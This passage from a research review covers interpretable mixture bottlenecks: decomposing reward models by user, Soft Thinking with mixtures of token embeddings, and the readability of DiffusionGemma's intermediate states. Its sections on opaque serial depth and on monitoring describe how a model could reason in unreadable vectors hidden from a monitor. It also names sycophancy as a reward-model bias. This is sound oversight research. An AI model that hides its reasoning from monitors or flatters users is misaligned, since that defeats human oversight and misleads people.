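Most shortcuts are harder to find because they are part of the answers themselves. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes an ordinary reward model whose scores correlate strongly with answer length, and more weakly with tone and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The paper treats these as biases to be trained away, but a component for length might also reflect a real taste. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count alone predicted only 50.8% of the choices in their own data.

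### Taking away the individual part

The method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's own deviation from it. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, which leaves the individual components arbitrary, as the section on uniqueness explained. The researchers therefore inspect only the shared direction that w̄ produces and each user's complete direction. Training penalises large values of both w̄ and δ_u. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures what the users' deviations contribute.

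They compared the method with the corrected LoRe on 200 Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They held out whole conversation turns so that answers from the same exchange wouldn't appear in both the training and test data.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | not trained on these data | 0.64 |
| LoRe | 0.995 | 0.61 |
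| Reward Basis Decomposition | 0.725 | 0.67 |

LoRe had largely memorised its training pairs. With eight components, it has 32,768 adjustable numbers in the components alone, and there were only about 27,000 training pairs. Components learned this way describe those particular pairs, so inspecting the components would reveal little about the users.

The comparison is not evidence that negative weights are better. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to the penalties, which LoRe did not have in this test. The results with one component support their explanation. With one component, both methods rank answers the same way for nearly every user, but LoRe came within 0.004 of the pretrained model while the new method was about 0.03 above it.

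The individual parts added nothing measurable. Setting them all to zero changed test accuracy by 0.0007, well within the variation between runs. Removing the penalty on them made no difference, and neither did using only users with at least 200 or 250 pairs. For 60 new users, learning individual weights from five pairs gave an accuracy of 0.654, while the shared direction alone gave 0.666. With 50 pairs per user, the individual weights still gave only 0.661. On PRISM, too, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's direction.

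The shared direction predicts choices, but a quite different direction can predict them about as well. Eldagla and colleagues divided the 941 users into two halves and learned a direction from each. On the second half's test pairs, the two directions had accuracies of 0.670 and 0.672, and the scores they gave those pairs had a correlation of 0.92, but the cosine similarity between the directions was only 0.37. This can happen when answers differ much more in some coordinates than in others. Suppose the differences between answers are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). The direction (1, 0) scores both at 10, and the direction (1, 2) scores them at 10.2 and 9.8, so the two directions make the same choices with almost the same confidence. But their cosine similarity is only 0.45, and a person who compared each with a concept lying along the second coordinate would describe them differently.

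Equal accuracy can also hide real differences between people. Participants in PRISM rated answers on a scale up to 100, and some used more of the scale than others. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate slope and offset for each rater to convert rewards into ratings, and moved these towards the average for raters with little data. This cut the typical error in predicting a rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting someone's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher, but the Bradley–Terry formula did assign better probabilities to the choices. Eldagla and colleagues judged the individual parts by accuracy, which can't detect differences in how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

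### Planted tastes

The method may show no benefit on real data because it cannot find individual tastes. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, each with likes and dislikes among ten concepts, who all judged the same 1,200 answers. If each user had judged answers written for them, a single reward could have succeeded by detecting which answers were tailored to any user. The users disagreed on 37% of the pairs.

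In one run, accuracy was 52% with a shared direction and 91% with the user's own. Using another user's direction instead lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points in that run and by an average of 40 over four runs. On the real datasets, the drop was about zero. So the method can find individual tastes when they are strong and have the form it assumes.

These data also show what positive weights cost. With a single component, LoRe scored 0.51, barely above chance, and the method with signed weights scored 0.89. Softmax over one component always gives it a weight of 1, so every user has the same reward. If the component v rewards short answers, a user who likes long ones needs −v, and no positive weight on v can produce it. Adding −v as a second component solves the problem, because

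w₁v + w₂(−v) = (w₁ − w₂)v

If the two components are v and −v, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.6v, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.8v. With two components, LoRe scored 0.888, which closed the gap.

When people's tastes differ in more than one way, a shorter list of components can be harder to interpret. With signed weights, a model needs one component for each scale on which people differ. With positive weights, it needs two per scale if each component is to represent one end, so ten scales take 20 components. Fewer components can produce the same choices. For example, with scales for brevity and formality, positive mixtures of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) can produce a preference in any direction. But a liking for long answers is then an equal mixture of the last two, (−0.5, 0). Tested separately, one of these two components favours long formal answers and the other long casual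 ones, so neither represents the taste for length alone.

The score of 0.89 with one component shows that accuracy can be misleading. The artificial users differed on ten concepts, yet one direction and its opposite predicted nearly nine in ten of their choices. Someone who relied on the score might conclude that these users differed in only one way. In further tests with planted tastes, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's learned direction was closer to that user's planted direction than to any other user's. The signed method did better than LoRe but matched only about half of the users correctly.

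They also planted tastes in the PRISM data, where users have far fewer pairs. They removed any existing preference along a chosen direction, then made half of the users favour it and half oppose it. When the planted signal was half the size of a typical difference between answers, test accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so having few pairs per user does not by itself prevent the method from finding a taste of that strength. At eight times that strength, accuracy was still 0.83, but the alignment between the learned components and the planted direction, by their measure, fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Accuracy was again no guide to how well the components matched the planted direction.

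### What each control can detect

Planting tastes tests whether a method can recover components that are known to exist. Swapping in another user's weights tests whether a user's weights describe that specific user, and setting the individual parts to zero tests whether the model needs them. The last two tests would have exposed a problem with the 0.98 result. A preference for text without brackets works equally well for every user, so accuracy would have stayed near 0.98 with another user's weights or with none.

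Another common control would have missed the error. Eldagla and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs and retrained, and accuracy fell to chance, as expected. It would also have fallen to chance with the formatting error, because the brackets would have been on the answer labeled as preferred half the time.

Written descriptions of users, like weights, need to be compared with those of other users. Ryan and colleagues used language models to write a description of each PRISM user from past choices, and a judge model to check whether it strongly matched what the user had said they wanted. With the largest model, 56% of the descriptions matched. But descriptions of randomly chosen other users matched 46 to 47% of the time, so most of the apparent success came from statements that fit many people.

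Eldagla and colleagues say that their results do not show that people lack individual preferences. The data may contain tastes that are weaker than the planted ones or take a different form, and the study covers only two datasets and one pretrained reward model. Both controls also base the artificial users' choices on the 4,096-number vectors, so they do not test whether the pretrained model loses information about tastes when it converts text into those vectors. That model learned to give everyone the same reward. If it discarded a quality that matters to only a few people, no set of weights on its vectors could recover that taste.

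## Whether a large language model can work through a readable mixture of words

A language model already has a large set of named vectors, because it stores a vector called an embedding for each token in its vocabulary and looks up these embeddings when it reads text. If some point in the model passed on only weighted averages of these embeddings, the components would be words and pieces of words, and a reader could see from the weights which ones were in the mixture. Nobody would have to label data or test components to find out what they stand for.

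The obvious place for such a mixture is the step from one token to the next. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in text, before they answer. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, the model samples one token from these probabilities, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Because the probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, they could also serve as weights for a mixture of token embeddings.

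A one-hot set of weights gives the embedding of a single token, which is the only kind of input the model received in training. The single-component test therefore gives the model ordinary input, and only the mixtures are unfamiliar, which is the reverse of the earlier problem.

### Soft Thinking

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) feeds mixtures of token embeddings to trained models without further training. While the model reasons, each new input is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. In practice, the method keeps only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model switches to ordinary tokens to write its answer.

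The hope is that the model can follow several lines of reasoning at once. The true probability of an answer is an average over all the tokens that could come next:

P(answer) = p₁P(answer | token 1) + … + p_KP(answer | token K)

Soft Thinking replaces this average with a single calculation, P(answer | z). The two would be equal if the rest of the model responded linearly to z, because the output for any mixture would then be the weighted average of the outputs for its components. A transformer isn't linear, so the single calculation only approximates the average, and the method repeats this approximation at every reasoning step.

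Because the models had never received mixtures, they sometimes began to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been nearly certain of the next token for a set number of steps in a row. With this rule, Soft Thinking had a higher average accuracy than ordinary reasoning for all three models tested. The largest gain was 2.48 percentage points, from 83.84% to 86.32%, for QwQ-32B on four sets of mathematics and science problems. The largest reduction in tokens, counting only correct solutions, was 22.4%, with a different model. On programming problems, the accuracy gains were between 0.48 and 0.90 percentage points.

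About two thirds of the 2.48-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Soft Thinking solved 25 and ordinary reasoning solved 23 on average. The gain also depends on the stopping rule, and Zhang and colleagues reported the best results from several settings of it. Without the rule, Soft Thinking's accuracy on AIME was 73.33%, compared with 76.88% for ordinary reasoning, and its accuracy on one of the programming tests was about five points lower than that of ordinary reasoning.

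### The most probable token takes over

In *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same software on three models and eight benchmarks, ending the reasoning only when the end marker became the most probable token. Soft Thinking scored worse than ordinary sampling on every model, by an average of 2.3 to 7 points.

One of their examples shows why. A model began its reasoning with "Okay," and then gave "so" a weight of 0.56 and "let" a weight of 0.44. If it had continued both, it should next have given a total probability of about 0.44 to words that follow "let", mainly "me" and "'s". Instead it gave 0.90 to "I", which follows "so", and less than one in a million each to "me" and "'s".

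To see whether this was typical, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million steps. At each step they tested, they ran the model on the whole mixture, on its most probable token alone and on its second most probable token alone. The predictions from the mixture were almost the same as those from the first token, and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second. So testing the largest component alone does show what the mixture does, but only because the rest of the mixture has little effect on the model's predictions.

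They also made mixtures with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and tracked them through the layers with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate vectors to show which tokens those vectors make most likely. For the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed words that continue either token. After that, continuations of the first token dominated.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, also found a simpler reason: most of the mixtures consist almost entirely of one token. In QwQ-32B, the weights had an average entropy of 0.18, about the same as two tokens with weights of 0.956 and 0.044. When they replaced a mixture with its most probable token, the internal vectors before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Many of the mixtures also combined tokens like "(" and "{", so they reflected uncertainty about punctuation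 rather than about how to solve the problem.

Nearly one-hot weights are only part of the explanation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave a smaller model equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens, and the uncertainty in its predictions still collapsed in the last layers. The uncertainty did not collapse in a copy of the model with random parameters. Training a model to predict the next token therefore seems to make its predictions concentrate on one token, even when the tokens in the input mixture have equal weights.

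They also repeated the accuracy tests and found no gain. The table compares the three studies' results for QwQ-32B. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so luck affects its scores less than it affects AIME scores.

| Study | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, soft | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, with the stopping rule | 97.7% | 98.0% | 76.9% | 83.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, without it | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
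| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, best soft result | 97.1% | 96.8% | 77.3% | 76.3% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reproduced part of the saving in tokens. In their runs, Soft Thinking used up to 12% fewer tokens on AIME and up to 7% fewer on MATH-500.

### Putting chance back

Always following the most probable token makes a model's reasoning repetitive, and ordinary sampling avoids this by sometimes choosing another one. Wu and colleagues restored the element of chance by adding a random number g_k to the logarithm of each probability:

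w = softmax((log p + g)/T)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token gets the largest weight exactly as often as ordinary sampling would pick it. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature is 0.5, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.2. The weights become 0.20 and 0.80, so this time the mixture is mostly the second token.

With this change, average accuracy was 1 to 1.6 points higher than with ordinary sampling for all three models. Most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking comes from the randomness, which ordinary sampling also has. The remaining gain of about a point over ordinary sampling may come from the extra information in the mixture. Wu and colleagues don't attribute this gain to parallel reasoning, which they doubt existing models can do.

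Models trained for the purpose may behave differently. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical results on how continuous inputs help a model track several lines of reasoning at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of this using a method called Coconut. It feeds a model's final internal vector back in directly, without turning it into a mixture of words. They trained a two-layer network from scratch to find paths through a graph. It was right 94.5% of the time with these vectors and 13.8% without them, and at each step the vectors favoured several possible next points on the path. But a twelve-layer network scored 61.6% with the vectors and 63.0% without them. A pretrained model, fine-tuned on a harder version of the task, scored 99.0% with them and 96.6% without, so it had mostly learned to find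 the answer without the intermediate steps.

### Training on mixtures

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained larger models to reason with mixtures, using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training makes the random choices that led to correct answers more likely. Plain Soft Thinking makes no random choices, so they added noise to each mixture:

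z′ = z + σn

Here n is a vector of random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. The log-probability of z′ is −‖z′ − z‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so training can move z towards the noisy vectors that led to correct answers. The noise was about a third as large as a typical embedding. It can push the input outside the region the mixtures fill, so the weights do not fully describe what the model received during training.

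Researchers trained three models with three to eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, both with mixtures of words and in the ordinary way. Accuracy with one attempt at each problem was broadly the same, but with 32 attempts the models trained on mixtures were more likely to get at least one right. One model solved 82.2% of problems within 32 attempts after training on mixtures and 78.7% after ordinary training, although its accuracy with one attempt was lower after training on mixtures, at 44.5% against 49.1%.

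The same model had solved 82.0% within 32 attempts before any of this training. Training with mixtures therefore preserved the variety of its attempts, which ordinary training reduced, but the mixtures may not be the cause. Butt and colleagues also trained a version at a temperature of 0.0001, where the weights are practically one-hot and only the noise distinguishes the input from an ordinary token. That version reached 81.5%, which suggests that the noise accounts for most of the effect.

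No matter how they trained a model, it generally did best with ordinary tokens in testing, and they did not reproduce the benefit that Zhang and colleagues reported. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures mainly during training and then returns to ordinary tokens. A model used this way is as readable as any other that writes out its reasoning, but the mixtures add nothing for a person to inspect.

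### A model that revises a whole passage at once

DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, uses mixtures of embeddings when it runs. It is a text diffusion model, so it starts with a passage of random tokens and improves them all together over a series of steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this process a person can read.

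The passage, called the canvas, has 256 positions. At each step, a transformer reads the whole canvas and scores every possible token at each position, using the context on both sides. It then samples a candidate token for each position. The model keeps the candidates it is confident enough about and fills the other positions with new random tokens. The next step can replace any token. The process usually takes 12 to 16 steps, and at most 48. For a longer text, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

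Tokens on the canvas would be a poor record of the model's progress by themselves, since many of them are random. So the model also passes on a second vector for each position:

s = softmax(a/T) · E

where a is the list of scores, E is the table of embeddings, and T is between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the step. This is exactly the mixture from the start of the report, with the whole vocabulary as its components. A small network transforms s, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas. The model can also consult the prompt, but its record of the prompt stays the same at every step. The canvas and the mixtures therefore carry everything that one step passes to the next. Unlike the models that Zhang and colleagues used, DiffusionGemma also receives these mixtures as a normal part of its design.

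### Opaque serial depth

A person can read the tokens on the canvas but may not be able to read the mixtures. Engels and colleagues show how much this matters using opaque serial depth, a measure introduced in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that does not pass through anything readable. The longer the chain, the more sequential reasoning a model could do without leaving a trace that a person can follow.

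The measure breaks a network into operations on at most two numbers. Operations that can run in parallel count once, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs. In a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output, the first layer needs a multiplication and a ReLU, which is 2 operations in a row. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a ReLU, which is 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which is 3, so the depth is 9. If a person could read the four values after the first layer, the longest unreadable chain would be 7 operations.

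In an ordinary language model, every token in the chain of thought is readable, so the count restarts at each token and long reasoning doesn't increase it. In DiffusionGemma, the count restarts at each step only if the mixtures are readable. The table gives upper bounds for DiffusionGemma and for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose architecture DiffusionGemma adapts.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
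|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the mixtures are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16 steps, the value would be about a third as large, still several times the depth of Gemma 4.

There is no agreed definition of "readable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging it by whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, or by whether training directly pushed that state to imitate human text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule that developers can apply before training a model and that excludes mixtures of token embeddings. They argue that a sum of embeddings has no clear counterpart in natural language. Even if the sum equaled the embedding of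 a real word, it would mean "the equivalent of this combination of plausible words" and not "this word comes next". Under that rule, DiffusionGemma would presumably keep the higher figure whatever anyone found by inspecting its mixtures. Engels and colleagues instead treat readability as a question to be tested by experiment.

### Cutting each mixture down to a few tokens

A mixture of the whole vocabulary is hard to read, even when every component has a name, because it has too many weights for anyone to go through. Different weights can also produce the same vector, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates. For instance, if the embeddings of four words lay at the corners of a square, an equal mixture of either diagonal pair would give the centre. The next step receives only the vector, so both mixtures would affect it in the same way.

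Engels and colleagues therefore tested how much of each mixture DiffusionGemma needs. They kept the weights of the most probable tokens and spread the remaining weight evenly over all the others. If the top three tokens are kept with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.04, for example, the other tokens share the last 0.06 equally. The evenly spread weight adds nearly the same vector whichever tokens are kept, scaled by the size of that weight, so the next step gets almost no information about which of the other tokens had been more probable.

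They made this change at every step and position, and measured performance on programming, mathematics and science questions. Performance matched the unmodified model's when they kept either the top eight tokens or every token with a probability of at least 0.03. These were the strictest cut-offs that did no harm, and keeping fewer tokens tended to lower performance. The 0.03 cut-off keeps at most 33 tokens, and only one when one token has nearly all the probability.

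This shows that the long tail of the mixture is unnecessary, on average, for these benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence of readability than the same result with one-hot weights would have been, because each mixture would then be a single word, with no varying weights that could hide information. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits, while a choice of eight carries about 122, and the eight weights can carry more. The network might also amplify small differences between those weights that a reader would ignore.

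The experiment by Engels and colleagues also doesn't test what any token does. They removed the tokens that DiffusionGemma could do without, which doesn't show whether the model uses the others in a way that matches their ordinary meanings. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, ran the model they studied on one token alone and compared its predictions with those from the mixture.

### What the remaining tokens are

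Engels and colleagues examined what the mixtures contain by having DiffusionGemma answer 800 prompts that people had written to chatbots. They collected the tokens that passed each cut-off and compared them with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it matched a final token at its own position or within ten places of it, or if its embedding was among the 50 nearest to the embedding of any of those final tokens.

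With the cut-off at 0.03, this explained more than 85% of the tokens even in the first steps, so most of what passes between steps appears to be guesses about the text the model is about to produce. With the top eight, many tokens remained unexplained, especially in late steps, when the model often gives nearly all the weight to one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning in them. The cut-off at 0.03 is the better evidence because it removes such tokens without any loss of performance.

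The test for an explained token is lenient, because it accepts up to 21 final tokens and 50 neighbours of each. Common words such as "the" appear within ten places of almost any token. Comparing the same tokens with the text of an unrelated answer would show how many matches arise by chance, as comparing people with randomly chosen others did for the descriptions of their tastes. The unexplained tokens matter out of proportion to their number, because they would include any reasoning that never reaches the final text.

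### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a second model could monitor DiffusionGemma by reading what it writes. In some tests, they added a hint to a question, and the monitor had to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. In others, a problem could be solved only with certain known theorems, and the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used one of them. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor.

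This is useful evidence about the model as people would use it, but it is weak evidence about the mixtures, which the monitor did not see. The answers ran over many canvases, and the model passes ordinary text from one canvas to the next, so the tests could miss hidden reasoning within a single canvas. A comparison was possible on only six of the twelve datasets. On five of the others, at least one of the models responded too little to the change in the question, and on the remaining one DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes a model harder to monitor, so its result may understate how readable its reasoning is.

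### Why a readable state does not reveal the method

Even if every mixture were perfectly readable, each would show only the state of the calculation at one moment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is far from an explanation of the algorithm. An ordinary chain of thought often does explain the algorithm, because the model learned from people who wrote out their reasoning in order. The successive drafts of a diffusion model don't necessarily follow that order.

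Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and had it give the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Reading the finished text from left to right would give the wrong idea of how the model reached the answer.

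In another case, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes produced the digit 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The intermediate states show this step but the answer does not, so being able to read them is an advantage here.

Mixtures at separate positions can also hide which words belong together. At the third step of the question about squares, the model gave roughly equal weight to two versions of its sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer, so the later words in one version were a place further along than in the other. Suppose the two versions were "big dog" and "small cat". The mixture would contain "big" and "small" at the first position and "dog" and "cat" at the second, just as it would if the versions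 were "big cat" and "small dog". By giving weight to both versions, DiffusionGemma does keep alternatives open, as Soft Thinking was supposed to. But Engels and colleagues found it doing this only for differences in spacing, and they have no convincing example of it holding two sentences with different meanings.

They warn that their results may not apply to other models. Multiplying the softmax weights by the table of embeddings pushes the vectors towards real words, and a different design might lack that push. Larger canvases would leave room for more reasoning before any finished text appears. Extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could also make the mixtures less readable, since that reward doesn't require a word's embedding to keep its usual meaning. Names taken from a vocabulary could therefore drift without hurting performance, as the names of Guide Labs'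 concepts did. Developers would therefore have to repeat these tests after further training.

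## How many components to use

A model that mixes word embeddings has as many components as its vocabulary has tokens. In most other designs, designers must choose the number of components, K, before training. K affects how much information the bottleneck can pass on, how finely the components can divide the data, and how many single-component tests a person has to run.

### What K limits

If the network selects exactly one of K components for each input, the bottleneck passes on at most log₂ K bits. Doubling K therefore adds only one bit to this limit, which is about 3.3 bits for ten components and 10 bits for 1,024.

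A small K does not protect against leakage. A soft mixture passes on K − 1 real numbers, since the weights sum to one and the others determine the last. If the decoder could distinguish weights only in steps of 0.1, ten components would allow 92,378 different mixtures, or 16.5 bits. Steps of 0.01 would allow about 42 bits, and exact arithmetic has no limit. Much of this information can be in weights that look negligible. The weights (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) and (0.997, 0.002, 0.001) look the same on a chart, but a decoder that multiplies the second weight by 1,000 gets 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

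Noise gives a firmer limit. If a weight varies across inputs with standard deviation s, and the network adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation n, the noisy weight carries at most

½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

bits. That is half a bit when s and n are equal, and 3.3 bits when the noise is a tenth as large as the variation. Sparsity also helps. Keeping only the two largest of ten weights, and rescaling them to sum to one, leaves 45 possible pairs and one real number instead of nine.

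### How many components are in use

A bank of 64 components may use only a few of them. The effective number of components is the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

exp(−(w₁ ln w₁ + … + w_K ln w_K))

For the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, so the effective number is about 2.6. The earlier measure based on squared weights also ranges from 1 to K, but it gives 1.9 because small weights have less influence on it.

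Computing this both for each input and for the average weights over all inputs shows whether the weights vary between inputs. Suppose half the inputs have the weights above and the other half have (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Each input uses about 2.6 components, but the average weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which gives 3.3. If the two figures are equal, every input has the same weights and the bottleneck passes on no information about the input. This happens when the same component gets all the weight every time, but also when every input has equal weights on all K components. A readable layer usually has a low figure for each input and a much higher one overall.

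### What changes as K grows

If a model has too few components, a single component has to represent unrelated things. For example, Wang and colleagues needed 20 style tokens instead of ten to get a clean token from their noisier recordings. If there are too many, several components may each represent part of the same thing, or some may do nothing.

In *AtomDisc*, Zhang, Shen and Sun (2025) measured both effects in a system that gives a language model a code for each atom in a molecule. A network represents the atom and its surroundings as a vector, and hard selection replaces that vector with the nearest of K codes. They then compared the codes with functional groups, the standard arrangements of atoms that chemists recognise. These groups were not used to train the codes.

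| Codes available | Share in use | Share covering several functional groups | Information about the functional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94.5% | 37.6% | 0.530 |
| 512 | 91.2% | 31.3% | 0.582 |
| 1,024 | 86.5% | 25.2% | 0.608 |

The last column is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the group. Larger tables had sharper codes but left more of them unused. Codes get sharper partly just because there are more of them. If each of the seven million atoms in the training data had its own code, every code would belong to one functional group, but the list would be too long to read. Zhang, Shen and Sun also consider it a drawback that each code supplies less information in a larger table, but this is mostly because the total is divided among more codes and grows much more slowly than their number. They chose 512 codes because the first doubling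 added about 10% to the information and the second less than 5%.

Using two components for one concept can be useful. Hydroxyl, an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, is a single functional group, but one code mainly covered exposed hydroxyls on chains and another covered hydroxyls attached to rings. Swapping the two codes changed the language model's predictions of how well molecules dissolve in water. Allowing only one component per functional group would have merged the codes and lost this distinction.

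Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) found in *Less Is More* that adding components beyond a certain point made results worse in image classification. They started from a trained classifier of bird photographs. For each photograph they made 300 maps, one per neuron, showing which parts of the picture mattered to the result through that neuron. They then rebuilt these maps as weighted sums of fewer component maps, using only non-negative weights. For comparison, they outlined the features that a birdwatching guide uses to identify five species, such as the cedar waxwing's yellow belly.

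Kondapaneni and colleagues tried between 3 and 250 components. For most species, the overlap with the guide's features improved up to 25 components and then declined. Adding components would normally raise the overlap score, because it uses the best-matching component for each feature. The decline suggests that the components had become fragments of features, although the fitting ran for at most 200 rounds, which may have been too few for the largest sets. The researchers chose ten components because people can take in only about seven things at once.

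Even with ten components, some were too narrow and others too broad. The method split a waxwing's two white wing stripes into separate components, though the guide counts them as one feature, and it combined a sparrow's orange beak and striped crown into one component. It isn't clear that changing K would fix both problems. The method also has no bottleneck, so the figure of 25 doesn't indicate how many components a bottleneck needs.

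### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

In some models, accuracy hardly depends on K. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) describes a model that predicts an outcome by adding up one curve for each input feature. Each curve is a weighted sum of K basis functions shared by all the features, and the weights can be negative. On three datasets, accuracy was not very sensitive to K. Radenovic and colleagues recommend using 100 basis functions, or 200 if the model includes pairs of features, and they used 100 even for a dataset with only eight features. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the curves and the data, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

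This is convenient when people read only the finished curves, because the basis functions then need no meaning of their own. In a mixture bottleneck, people read the components themselves. If accuracy is flat between 20 and 200 components, it gives no reason to prefer either number, but 200 components take ten times as much work to inspect.

The temperature can also change which components appear at a fixed K. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compresses the task vectors for eight image tasks into four components. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning on one task makes to a model's parameters. Each component is a softmax mixture of the eight task vectors, so the temperature affects what a component is made of rather than how much of it an input uses. The accuracy column shows the accuracy of a single model built from the four components, relative to models fine-tuned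 on each task separately.

| Temperature | Reconstruction error | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.336937 | 0.733 |
| 1 | 0.336935 | 0.707 |
| Cut by 10% every 500 steps | 0.338606 | 0.640 |
| Cut by 20% every 500 steps | 0.336935 | 0.649 |

At a temperature of 5, several tasks contributed to each component. When the temperature was cut fastest, the components became easy to describe. One combined traffic signs with two sets of handwritten or photographed digits, another combined textures with satellite images, a third was mostly cars, and the fourth was mostly scenes. The reconstruction error was practically the same as at 5, so the change in the components could not be detected from it. But the model built from the easily described components was eight points less accurate. With a second way of combining the components, accuracy differed by only about two points between the settings.

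Comparisons between values of K have to allow for temperature too, because the same temperature spreads the weights more widely when there are more components. If one score is 3 higher than all the others and T is 1, the leading component has a weight of 0.69 when K is 10 but only 0.17 when K is 100. Restoring the weight to 0.69 with 100 components requires lowering T to about 0.56. Unless T is adjusted, an experiment that varies the number of components also varies how concentrated the weights are.

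### What topic models show about fit and readability

Researchers have argued about K longest in topic modelling, where the components are topics and each document is a mixture of them. They usually chose K using held-out likelihood, the probability the model gives to words in documents it was not trained on.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether this also selects topics that people understand. They trained three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. More topics improved the predictions in every case. On Wikipedia, the perplexity of one kind, which allows for topics tending to occur together, fell from about 1,870 to about 1,615.

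They then gave crowd workers two tests. The first was the word-intruder test that Iyyer and colleagues later used. The second tested the weights by showing workers the title and opening of a document with four topics, three of which had the largest weights in that document, and asking them to pick the one that did not belong. Eight workers did each task.

Topic models that predicted held-out text better tended to produce topics that people found harder to interpret. Models that allow topics to be related usually had the best held-out likelihood and the least readable topics. Even a topic with an obvious theme could contain a stray word, such as "taxis" in a topic whose other top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, the word added from outside the topic, although the model had put it there.

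The trend combines differences between kinds of model with differences in K, so it does not prove that adding topics always makes them harder to read. In the test of the weights, two of the three kinds of model did about equally well at every K. Chang and colleagues also point out that an intruder from a neighbouring topic is harder to spot when topics are closely related. But the study is good evidence that held-out accuracy can't replace human judgement, because the two can move in opposite directions.

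Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers turned to automatic scores of coherence. The most common, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two of a topic's top words occur together with how often they would by chance:

log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

If two words each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.5%, the score is 3.91/5.30, or about 0.74. If they occur together only as often as expected by chance, the score is 0. Early studies found that such scores matched people's judgments of older topic models.

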